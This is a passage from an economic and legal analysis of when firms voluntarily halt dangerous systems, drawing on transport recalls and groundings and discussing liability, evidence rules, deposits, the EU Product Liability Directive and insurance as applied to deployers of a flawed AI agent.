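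Raechel and Jacqueline Houck died in California in 2004 in a Chrysler PT Cruiser rented from Enterprise. Chrysler had already recalled the model because of a faulty hose. The hose leaked steering fluid, and the sisters lost control and hit a truck (Claims Journal, 2012). US law barred dealers from selling new cars under recall but let rental companies keep renting out recalled cars.

*Mom Launches Fight Against Enterprise Rental Car Company* (Kreider, 2012) reports that in February 2012 Enterprise, the largest US rental company, still opposed a law to close that gap. ABC News reported that Hertz was the only major company willing that summer to sign a pledge not to rent out recalled cars. By late September the other large companies had changed their positions, and companies with more than 93% of the market supported the bill.

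A rental company that grounds recalled cars on its own loses business to companies that don't. A law removes that disadvantage, so free-riding would explain why companies that had refused to act alone came to accept a rule for everybody. But the Houcks' mother was also campaigning publicly against Enterprise, and the regulator had begun investigating how quickly rental companies repaired their cars. The companies may have changed their minds mainly to escape bad publicity.

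Congress took another three years to pass a law. Signed on 4 December 2015, it requires rental companies to ground cars with open recalls until the cars are repaired, but exempts fleets of 35 cars or fewer (Auto Rental News, *Safe Rental Car Act Passes as Part of Highway Bill*, 2015). Carmakers were divided even though they issue the recalls. In a House speech, *Raechel and Jacqueline Houck Safe Rental Car Act* (2015), Capps listed General Motors and Honda among the bill's supporters and named Chrysler and Ford as exceptions.

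The people most at risk were the companies' own customers, who could not easily tell that a car was under recall. If they had known, many would have gone elsewhere, and the companies would have had a strong reason of their own to ground the cars.

### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, bad data from a sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

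Regulators did not ground the aircraft after the first crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals while Boeing worked on the software. After that crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX jets on the day of the second crash. On 11 March China ordered its airlines to stop flying their 96 MAX jets, and Indonesia also grounded the type. Cayman Airways, Gol of Brazil and Aeroméxico stopped flying theirs without an order from their own regulators. British and European regulators grounded the type on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, and Boeing expressed full confidence in the aircraft.

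Southwest, American and United kept flying their 72 MAX jets until 13 March, when the FAA reversed its position and grounded them, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Boeing then recommended grounding all 371 MAX jets worldwide. The US ban lasted 20 months.

By continuing to fly, the three US airlines avoided three days of cancellations. They weren't free-riding in any useful sense, because a grounding in China didn't protect passengers on US flights. A crash would have killed their own passengers and crews and badly damaged their business, so they had strong reasons to stop. They more likely believed the FAA and Boeing, or trusted their own pilots to handle the fault. The episode fits honest disagreement better than free-riding. Regulators disagreed too, so for several days an airline's duty to stop depended on which country it flew from.

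### The MD-11 cargo jets in November 2025

On 4 November 2025 the left engine tore off a UPS MD-11, a three-engined cargo jet, during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed all three people on board and twelve on the ground, the German aviation site aero.de reported in *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). Most of the victims had no part in the flight, unlike the passengers who died on the 737 MAX.

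This time the manufacturer acted first. On Friday 7 November Boeing recommended that all three operators of the MD-11 freighter suspend flights while it did further analysis, according to Air Cargo News. Brennan, Katz and FitzGerald (2025) report in *FAA Orders Grounding of MD-11 Planes After Kentucky Crash* that UPS announced late that day that it was grounding its MD-11s, and that FedEx later said it was doing the same. On Saturday the FAA banned all MD-11 flights until operators had inspected their aircraft and made any repairs by a method it approved.

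FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection* describes the FAA's order as formalising what UPS and FedEx had already decided. Together, those two companies operated 57 of the jets. The third operator, Western Global, owned 12 and was flying six of them.

UPS and FedEx compete for the same parcels, so either might have gained by continuing to fly its MD-11s while the other stopped. But FedEx had 28 of the jets and UPS had 29, so stopping together left neither with much of an advantage over the other. Western Global was far too small to take over their business. The MD-11 also made up only about 9% of UPS's fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx, UPS Ground MD-11 Fleets* (2025), and both companies had plans for moving the freight in other ways. But the halt came just before the busiest weeks of the year, and Michigan Public (2025) reported warnings that a long grounding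 could delay holiday deliveries.

UPS and FedEx started the halt voluntarily, but by the next day an order had made it compulsory. Nobody can tell whether they would have continued it through Christmas without the order. The ban was still hurting FedEx's results in its fourth financial quarter, which ended in May 2026, according to *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026).

In April, the Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey (2026) urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. But FedEx put its MD-11s back into service and plans to retire them by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

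### Cruise and Waymo in October 2023

In August 2023 a California commission allowed two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise kept its service running for another three weeks.

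California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). According to KQED, it acted partly because Cruise had failed to disclose full details of a collision. Within three days, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in every other city, saying it needed to rebuild public trust (Fortune, 2023). Cruise ran its own driving system, so there was no separate manufacturer to advise it to stop.

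The order did not affect Waymo, which kept driving and stood to gain Cruise's passengers. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A later California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company holding a permit for driverless public service, with 61.5 million miles driven since 2023.

Waymo's decision to keep operating after Cruise halted its fleet is weak evidence of free-riding, because Waymo used a different driving system and nobody had shown that it shared Cruise's flaw. Passengers who switched from Cruise to Waymo may well have been safer. Cruise's halt still probably benefited Waymo by removing a competitor and a source of accidents that might have turned the public and regulators against both companies.

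### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo has since had to decide several times whether to take its own cars off some roads. In September 2025 one slowed for a school bus but drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software released from 20 August until a new version replaced it on 5 November.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove slowly into floodwater that it had detected on a 40mph road. The company restricted driving the same day in places and weather where its cars might encounter floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Four days later it decided to formally recall 3,791 vehicles.

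Freeway construction zones were harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six incidents in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Every affected car had the update by 29 June.

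That repair reached all 3,871 cars in 13 days because Waymo owns them and can update them itself. An AI developer could likewise update a model on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded.

The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury. On 11 November the California DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, but continued its service on ordinary streets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways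 After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo issued two recalls the same month, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, and the other how they respond to police and others directing traffic by hand. Each covers all 4,488 cars. Waymo had corrected the traffic-direction fault before it filed the recall, but its only remedy so far for the freeway fault is to keep the cars off freeways.

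In April and May, Waymo stopped quickly but restarted before it had solved the problem. It may have believed each repair would work, although the lost revenue gave it a motive to believe so. Under California's order, Waymo has to satisfy the regulator before its cars can return to the freeway.

A halt is also not always safer. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, a halt there protects road workers but puts some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis in more danger.

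### What helped companies to stop voluntarily

| Case | Who stopped first | Who kept running | The manufacturer's position | Was an order needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, 2012 | Hertz, by pledge | Other rental companies | It had recalled the cars | Not for the largest companies, which pledged before the 2015 law |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines | Three US airlines, for three days | Confidence until 13 March, then a halt | Yes, for the US airlines |
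| MD-11, 2025 | UPS | No large rival | It recommended a halt | Not to begin the halt |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise | Waymo, with a different system | Cruise ran its own system | Yes in California, no elsewhere |
| Waymo on freeways, spring 2026 | Waymo | Not applicable | Waymo ran its own system | No |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Waymo | Not applicable | Waymo ran its own system | Yes in California, no elsewhere |

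A visible accident came before the halts in all four main cases, much as local outbreaks led parents to vaccinate in Oster's study. But an accident wasn't always enough to bring a prompt halt. The 737 MAX flew for over four months after its first crash, Cruise kept operating for three weeks after the collision, and the rental companies made their pledges eight years after the Houcks' deaths. Waymo's restrictions in spring 2026 are an encouraging exception, because the company acted on incidents in which apparently nobody was hurt.

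A manufacturer's advice seems to matter a lot when it is clear and public. UPS and FedEx grounded the affected planes within hours of Boeing's recommendation, while the US airlines kept flying the MAX as long as Boeing defended it. If the developer of the ten firms' model told all of them to halt, none could easily claim that the flaw was harmless. But such advice is not always enough. The rental companies kept renting out recalled cars, even though a recall is itself a warning from the manufacturer.

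Boeing also had only three operators to persuade. With so few, each could see whether the others had stopped flying the aircraft, and the two most important had similar numbers of planes to ground. Hundreds of companies running the same AI agent would find it much harder to keep track of one another.

Spare capacity makes a halt cheaper. If each of the ten deployers had a simpler backup service that preserved 80% of the agent's profit, halting would cost each firm $0.4m a month instead of $2m. That is less than the $0.5m a halt saves the firm in expected losses, so every firm would halt out of self-interest. In this example, the backup must preserve more than 75% of the profit to have this effect, and it must not share the flaw.

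A company that expects an order within days also gives up very little by stopping early. If the ten firms expected an order in three days, halting immediately would cost each about $0.2m in profit and save it about $0.05m in expected losses. A reputation for acting first would need to be worth only $0.15m to make up the difference. UPS and FedEx may have made a similar calculation, so their halt is poor evidence that companies would stop for months when no order was likely.

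Four chosen cases can't establish how much each of these conditions matters, because several changed at once. The MD-11 operators had spare aircraft, clear advice from Boeing and a grounding order on the way, and any one of these might have been enough to make them stop flying. Famous cases are also unrepresentative, because the public seldom hears about a company that quietly withdraws a dangerous machine or keeps running one without an accident.

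The cases also differ in whom the halt protected. In the first two, most of the danger was to rental customers and MAX passengers, so the companies had a commercial reason to protect them. The MD-11 and the robotaxis endangered people on the ground or on the road who had never bought anything from the operator, and the ten firms' agents do the same. The closest parallel to an unprompted AI halt is probably Waymo's freeway restriction from 19 May to 25 June 2026, which the company imposed without an order and which protected road workers as well as passengers. But it lasted only 37 days, and Waymo could keep earning money on ordinary streets.

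## Liability for harm done by systems left running

Most of the transport companies that stopped voluntarily had something of their own to protect, such as customers or crews. When the harm falls mainly on strangers, a court can give a company a similar reason to stop by making it pay for that harm.

If the firm at fault in the ten-deployer example had to bear the whole $1,500m cost of an accident, running its agent would cost it an expected $15m a month against $2m of profit, so it would halt. Each of the other nine would also halt, without needing a promise from the rest. A firm halts once an accident would cost it more than $200m, so it would halt even if the victims recovered only 11% of their losses.

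### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of the court's standard. If that standard requires a halt once a serious flaw is public, both rules lead the ten firms to halt.

Strict liability and negligence differ more when nobody has found the flaw yet. A strictly liable firm pays for accidents caused by flaws it never looked for, so it has a reason to look. Under negligence it has that reason only if the standard of care also covers testing and monitoring. A court applying strict liability has to establish only the harm and its cause, while under negligence it must also work out what a careful firm would have done.

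Varian shows that the better rule depends on how the parties' precautions combine. Suppose two parties gain v₁ and v₂ if a system works, P is the chance that it works, and each unit of party 1's effort costs c₁. Left alone, party 1 stops adding effort when v₁P′ = c₁, where P′ is the increase in P from one more unit. If party 1 must pay a fine of v₂ whenever the system fails, it stops when

(v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁,

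which is the best point for the two parties together. Under total effort, a unit of effort does the same good whoever supplies it, so the fine should fall on the party whose effort is cheapest. Lawyers call this party the "least-cost avoider".

If the developer of the ten firms' model could repair it for $5m, while halting all ten agents would cost $20m a month, this principle would make the developer liable. Until a repair exists, each firm can remove only its own agent's risk, and each halt is worth its cost, so liability has to fall on each firm that keeps its agent running.

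Compensation can also make its recipients careless. If party 1 pays v₂ to party 2 after every failure, party 2 receives v₂ whether or not the system works, and has no reason to take care. Under total effort this does no harm in Varian's model, because party 2's effort costs more and the best outcome doesn't use it. When the outcome depends on the weakest link, one careless party is enough to cause a failure, so strict liability doesn't generally produce the best result.

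Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A party that meets the standard of care owes nothing, and one that falls short pays for the other's losses. If the court sets the standard at the best level of care, it is in each party's interest to meet it when the other does. The same rule works when the outcome depends on the parties' total effort.

Strict liability's weakness matters less when most of the victims are outsiders, who take no precautions in these examples. In the weakest-link version of the ten-deployer example, outsiders lose an expected $100m a month as long as any system is running. A firm that has switched off its system can't have caused the accident, so it owes nothing under either rule. If the firms still running split the damages equally, each expects to pay at least $10m a month, which is five times its profit, so all ten halt.

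### When a careful deployer would halt

A well-known American test for negligence comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. This test is the same as the halting rule with everyone's losses included. In the ten-deployer example, a deployer would be negligent if it kept its system running once the monthly chance of an accident passed 0.13%.

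A court would struggle to apply the test to a new kind of flaw, because there are no accident records to estimate the probability from. If it wrongly decided that a careful firm halts only when the chance of an accident is above 2%, a firm facing a 1% chance would owe nothing and would keep its system running. Relying on industry practice could be worse, since each of the ten firms could point out that the other nine had also kept their systems running.

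A court applying the standard could reasonably accept a partial restriction, such as disabling web browsing, instead of a complete shutdown if the restriction removes most of the danger.

US negligence law is mainly state law, and it generally judges a company against what a reasonable company would have done given what it knew or should have known. A published warning therefore weakens the position of a firm that keeps its system running. A commentary in the legal database vLex notes that victims can use an earlier accident to prove that an owner had notice of a defect, so the owner's lawyer would advise making the repair. Similarly, a firm that had read the researcher's report would struggle to claim it didn't know about the flaw. But knowing about a flaw doesn't automatically create a duty to halt, and the firm could still argue that extra filters or human approval of payments were enough.

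### Whether a halt counts as a confession

A firm may worry that if it halts an AI system, victims will use the halt as evidence against it. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*) partly addresses this worry. If a firm takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the victim can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning.

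Suppose an agent leaks a clinic's files in March. The firm halts it in April and restarts it in May, and the agent leaks more files in June. Rule 407 stops the March victims, but not the June victims, from using the April halt to prove negligence. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) explains that a 1997 amendment clarified that the federal rule doesn't cover measures taken before the injury. The ten firms' flaw has hurt nobody yet, so this rule wouldn't protect a halt now if an accident followed a restart.

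A firm that never halts faces more accidents and still has to explain why it ignored the warning, so this is a poor reason to keep a system running. It is a better reason to wait until the repair works before restarting.

The rule has exceptions too. A judge may admit evidence of the halt to contradict a witness or, if the firm disputes the point, to show that a precaution was feasible. For example, if a firm claims it couldn't have switched off its agent, the judge may admit evidence that it did so the next day. The rule doesn't define which measures it covers, and courts have interpreted it differently.

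Texas has an additional provision that could discourage warnings. Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect is admissible to prove that defect. If a court treated an AI model as a product, a developer that wrote to its customers about a flaw would give them evidence against itself. Yet clear advice of this kind from the manufacturer helped ground the MD-11 fleets.

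### Deployers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose one of the ten firms has only $100m. It can't lose more than that, even counting both its own losses and any damages, so it expects to lose at most $1m a month by running its agent. The agent earns it $2m a month, so it keeps the agent running. The table shows how the decision depends on a firm's wealth under full liability.

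| What the firm has to lose | Expected monthly loss from running | Accident chance above which it halts |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | $1m | 2% |
| $200m | $2m | 1% |
| $500m | $5m | 0.4% |
| $1,500m or more | $15m | 0.13% |

With no liability, each firm halts only above 4%, so liability makes even the poorest firm in the table more careful. But victims of the remaining harm receive little or no compensation. A large company can put itself in a similar position by running a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

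Replacement makes this worse. Suppose the nine other firms can pay in full and therefore halt, and 80% of their users move to the firm with $100m. That firm now earns $16.4m a month but expects to lose only $8.2m (8.2% of $100m), so it continues. Liability has then shifted much of the business to the firm least able to pay for an accident.

Even the richest companies would be judgment-proof after a large enough disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares possible AI catastrophes with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Compulsory insurance is one response, but insurers' funds are also limited.

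### Proving whose system did it

A victim usually has to show whose system caused the harm, which may be impossible if stolen files appear online after all ten agents have handled them. In the example, a firm will keep its system running if it expects victims to trace fewer than about 10% of its accidents back to it, even if it would pay in full for each one they traced.

A court could instead divide the damages among the firms, but their incentive to halt then depends on how it divides them. Suppose all ten firms, including any that have halted, share the damages to outsiders from every accident equally. A firm that halts then saves $1m a month, a tenth of the $10m in expected harm it prevents, plus $0.5m of its own expected losses. That $1.5m is less than the $2m profit it gives up, so no firm halts. The victims are fully compensated, but the firms free-ride again. If only the firms still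 running share the damages, a firm saves over $10m by halting, so all ten halt.

Courts more often divide damages according to how risky each party's conduct was. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers’ Liability*, show that this apparently fair method can also go wrong under strict liability. In their example, two manufacturers each make one component of a product. A component is defective two thirds of the time if its maker is careless and one third of the time if its maker is careful. Consumers lose 90 if *both* components are defective, and taking care costs each maker 16.

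The expected harm is 40 if neither maker takes care, 20 if one does and 10 if both do. The best outcome is for exactly one to take care, for a total cost of 36. When only one does, the court charges the careless maker two thirds of the damages and the careful maker one third. Maker A's expected costs are then:

| | B takes care | B takes no care |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 21 | 22⅔ |
| **A takes no care** | 13⅓ | 20 |

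Maker A saves money by being careless whatever maker B does, and B is in the same position, so neither takes care and together they pay 40. Care by one maker reduces the harm by 20 but reduces that maker's bill by only 13⅓, because the other maker gets the rest of the benefit. If the careless maker had to pay all the damages whenever the other was careful, one maker would take care and the other wouldn't, which is the best outcome here.

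The opposite happens if *either* defective component is enough to cause the harm. Care then costs the two makers more than it saves them, but each still takes it in order to shift part of the liability to the other. Together they pay 82 instead of 80.

If an attack on an AI agent has to get past both the developer's filter and the deployer's, dividing liability by riskiness may leave both filters too weak. If getting past either one is enough, the two companies may spend too much. Guttel and Leshem find that a negligence rule avoids both problems when the court sets the standard correctly. Suppose that care costs companies A and B 20 each, and that if both were negligent, A would owe 90 of a harm of 100 and B would owe 10. A takes care to avoid paying 90. B would then be the only negligent party and would owe the full 100, so B takes care as well.

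*Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) models a chain of firms in which one failure makes every later firm fail too. If the first firm to fail pays for all the losses, firms early in the chain can spend more on precautions than the losses are worth. Every efficient rule in the model makes later firms bear some of the loss, because they might have failed anyway. The result could apply to AI agents that hand work to one another, as when one takes an order, another arranges payment and a third books delivery.

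### Making AI firms answer for one another

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability" for companies that develop the most advanced AI. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest. The proposal follows the example of American guaranty associations, in which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

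This scheme wouldn't necessarily cover the ten deployers, but their figures can illustrate it. Suppose each firm has $100m, and an accident costs every firm $50m and outsiders $1,000m. Under ordinary liability, outsiders can collect only the $50m that the firm at fault has left. If the other nine also had to contribute what they had left, outsiders would receive $500m.

Whether this leads a firm to halt depends on how the shares are calculated. If a halted firm still owes its full share, halting saves it only the $1m a month it expects to lose through its own accidents, so it keeps running. If halting reduces its share to zero, it also saves $4.5m in expected payments for the other nine firms' accidents, so it halts. The total saving shrinks as more firms stop, and with three still running it only just equals the $2m profit. Excusing halted firms also leaves less money for victims. Friedman's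 suggested formula would only partly reduce a halted firm's share, because halting reduces its revenue but not the size of its models.

Friedman relies more on companies watching one another. In the example, a firm that has to share residual damages gains $1m a month when another firm halts, twice as much as before, so it has more reason to press for safety agreements, audits and shared safety tools. Each firm would still prefer that the others do the pressing. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust review, but suggests that the law include an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

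One objection is that companies will take more risks if rivals pay for their failures, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman replies that rivals should pay only once the company at fault has run out of money. He also notes that companies that cannot pay the damages they owe already shift costs to the public, and that rivals are better able than the public to object. But bankrupting a company could hurt safety if it were close to an important safety advance, so he considers having rivals pay earlier, through loans to the company.

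Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, because the other firms owe nothing unless a court first finds somebody liable. If the flaw is shared, the accident that bankrupts one firm may also weaken the others just when they have to pay. In the example, it takes half of every firm's money.

### Money posted before deployment

Tan proposes that a company hand over money before it deploys a dangerous system, so that the money is still available if the company later goes bankrupt. An independent custodian could hold it in an escrow account, or a separate legal entity could hold it as part of a catastrophe bond. The company would get the money back after a safe deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

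The proposal answers the "cancellation effect" in Tan's model of the race to AGI. Suppose the first system launched has a 90% chance of being safe, launching it costs 10, and a disaster would cost each of two players 100. The winner takes a prize V and the loser gets nothing. The leader expects

0.9V − 0.1 × 100 − 10,

and the follower expects

−0.1 × 100.

If a player who waits will face an equally risky launch by the other, the expected disaster loss is the same whether the player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is then better whenever V is above 11.1 (10 divided by 0.9), even if the disaster would cost each player 1,000. When both players' losses are counted, launching is worthwhile only if V is above 33.3.

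A deposit breaks the symmetry because only the leader can lose it. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the disaster's cost to one player, or 200 here, to raise the leader's threshold to 33.3. This calculation assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. But under the certificate rule, an uncertified leader loses it whether or not harm follows. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 20 is enough, since (10 + 20) / 0.9 is also 33.3.

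Tan accepts that no company could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and sees deposits as most useful against disasters that society would survive. Smaller deposits would still discourage some launches. But a leader that expected total dominance might be willing to lose its deposit, so Tan would add a guaranteed share of the prize for the follower. Someone must also be able to verify the safety certificate.

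Deposits look more practical for ordinary deployers. If each of the ten firms lost a little over $1.5m of its deposit for every month it ran an agent with a serious published flaw, all ten would halt, even with no other liability. A firm with $100m could afford to deposit several months' worth. Because the penalty is for running the flawed agent, whether or not an accident follows, nobody would have to prove whose agent did the damage. But somebody would have to decide which flaws were serious enough to penalize, and firms whose agents were safe would lose money if a flaw was wrongly judged serious.

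### The EU directive from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected this date from 9 December. The directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without fault (Council of the European Union, 2024). Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

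A deployer counts as the manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own name, but generally not if it only uses another company's agent in its own offices. The directive also covers only certain harm to individuals, such as death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal-use data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover money an agent loses, and says JPMorgan leaves such losses to its customers.

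This gap is serious for the ten firms, whose agents share a flaw that lets attackers copy files and move money. The other nine firms couldn't claim their losses under the directive, and neither could many outsiders. If the directive covered 10% of outsiders' losses, running an agent would cost its owner an expected $1.5m a month, and the firm would keep it running. The firm would halt the agent only if the directive covered more than 15% of those losses.

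Where the directive does apply, it eases several of the difficulties above:

- A victim who faces excessive technical difficulty may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. When the defect lies in the underlying model, its developer may have to pay if the deployer can't.
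- An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and a contract can't limit what it owes an injured person.

A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence for certain products. The defence would be of little use to a firm that still controlled its agent after a researcher had published the flaw.

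European courts may consider a recall or other safety measure when deciding whether a product was defective, although the measure alone doesn't create a presumption of a defect. A firm's halt could therefore count against it more directly than under Rule 407. But halting prevents further claims, which should matter more to a firm that expects to pay them.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) links renewed calls for such a law to recent incidents with AI agents and to uncertainty over who is responsible for harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens in Parliament want a new liability law, while the centre-right argues that the AI Act is enough. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies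 whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would cover the developers of such models but not most of the businesses that deploy them.

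## Insurance and payment for lost business

A deployer that might have to pay damages often insures against them. Liability insurance pays for harm the deployer does to others, and the insurer can require precautions, including a halt, as a condition of cover. Business interruption insurance pays for income the deployer loses while its systems are down. If it also covered deliberate shutdowns, halting would cost the deployer less.

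Liability insurance can remove the incentive to halt that liability creates. If deployers were fully liable for harm to outsiders, an expected $10m a month, each of the ten would halt. But once an insurer has agreed to pay those damages for a fixed premium, the firm again risks only its own $0.5m and keeps the agent running. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging another $10m for each month the flawed agent runs, or by refusing to cover accidents caused by a published flaw.

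### Cover for a voluntary shutdown

Insurance that repaid 80% of the profit one of the ten deployers lost by halting would work like a backup service that preserved 80% of that profit. The halt would then cost the firm $0.4m a month and save it $0.5m, so the firm would halt. But if 80% of its users would move to equally risky rivals, the halt would save it only $0.1m, and the insurer would have to repay more than 95% of the lost profit to make halting worthwhile.

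Standard cyber policies don't pay for this kind of halt. VMIA's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2026), from the state insurer of Victoria in Australia, covers lost income only when a security breach has interrupted the business. If a breach is reasonably suspected, the insurer pays for lawyers and investigators but doesn't replace income. So the ten firms would receive nothing for halting over a flaw that nobody had exploited.

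Beazley's *Renewal Schedule* (2026), for a small British sports association, covers both security breaches and system failures. It defines a system failure as an "unintentional and unplanned interruption", which excludes switching off an agent on purpose. But it also lists an extension called "Voluntary Shutdown Coverage", so insurers do sell such cover, even in a package that costs £124 a year before tax. The schedule doesn't include the conditions for claiming under the extension, so it is unclear whether it could help the ten firms. If those conditions required a customer to suspect an intrusion into its own systems, a published flaw alone wouldn't qualify.

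Policies also set a waiting period and pay for lost income only if the interruption outlasts it. The wait is eight hours in the Beazley policy and in Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025), and ten in BCS Insurance Company's *Cyber Insurance July 2023 to June 2024*. Once an interruption passes eight hours, Beazley's policy appears to cover the loss from the first hour, minus £1,000. A firm that restarts after seven hours would therefore get nothing, while one that restarts after nine would recover nearly all its loss, which slightly rewards a late restart.

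The limit on payments matters more in a long halt. Beazley's policy pays at most £500,000 a year for income lost to system failures. A firm losing £2m a month would reach that limit in about eight days. Both Beazley and VMIA exclude "loss of market", so the firm would bear the loss of customers who left for good.

### False claims and the source of the money

Shutdown cover can tempt a firm to invent or exaggerate a danger. Suppose competition is about to cut an agent's monthly profit from $2m to $1m. If the insurer repays 80% of the earlier profit, the firm gets $1.6m by halting the agent and $1m by running it. VMIA's terms reduce this temptation by taking into account what the business would probably have earned and whether it could have limited the interruption by other means.

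When halting costs a firm less, the firm also has less reason to prevent flaws. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay part of each loss. In the example, they can make the firm bear only up to 25% of its lost profit, because above that it would keep its agent running.

An insurer could pay only after an outside warning, such as a notice from the model's developer. Firms could not then collect by inventing a danger, but the first firm to notice a real flaw would get nothing, even though its warning might protect everyone. The insurer could instead pay provisionally and ask an independent examiner to check the claim later. Firms would also have to buy the cover before they learned of a flaw. The insurer Beazley, for example, excludes problems that arose before the policy began if managers could have foreseen a claim.

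If deployers buy their own insurance, free-riding returns in the decision whether to buy it. Over the years, fair premiums add up to what the insurer pays out. Each month of a halt therefore still costs an insured firm the full $2m, of which it loses $0.4m immediately and pays $1.6m through premiums. A firm that neither insures nor halts is $1.5m a month better off than one that does both. If all ten firms had to buy insurance and then halted, each would be $3m a month better off than if all ten kept running.

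Whoever would otherwise pay for the accident has a better reason to fund the halt. An insurer that covered all of one deployer's liability to outsiders would save $10m a month in expected claims if the deployer halted, so it would gain by paying $1.6m to replace the lost profit. If the policy paid less than $160m per accident, the halt would save the insurer less than it cost. A government could pay on the public's behalf, but firms might then take less care over what they deployed because taxpayers would compensate them for switching it off.

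### Insuring one deployer or all of them

An insurer normally pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them. Kunreuther and Heal say this is partly because it is hard to prove where damage began. The insurer's discount for a precaution therefore reflects only the reduced risk to that customer, not the reduced risk to others.

Suppose an insurer covers the $50m that each deployer would lose in an accident. If it insures only one of the ten firms, that firm's halt saves the insurer $0.5m a month. The firm, with its accident losses covered, would want $2m to halt, which is more than the insurer would pay. If the insurer covers all ten, the same halt saves it $5m, so it can pay the $2m and keep $3m. It comes out ahead only if it insures at least five of the firms, just as a single owner needed to own at least five to have a reason to halt.

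Kunreuther and Heal conclude that a monopoly insurer would reward customers for protecting one another, and that social insurance has the same advantage over a competitive market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* describes another problem with competition, which is that an insurer that spends money making its customers safer may lose them to a cheaper rival. But an insurer that covers all ten firms would face claims of $500m after a single accident, and it would still ignore harm to outsiders unless it also covered liability.

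### When insurers reduce risk

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when firms would otherwise take too little care and the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Firms may take too little care because they can't pay all the damages they might owe, because they share a reputation with the rest of their industry, or because their founders are overconfident. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the article.

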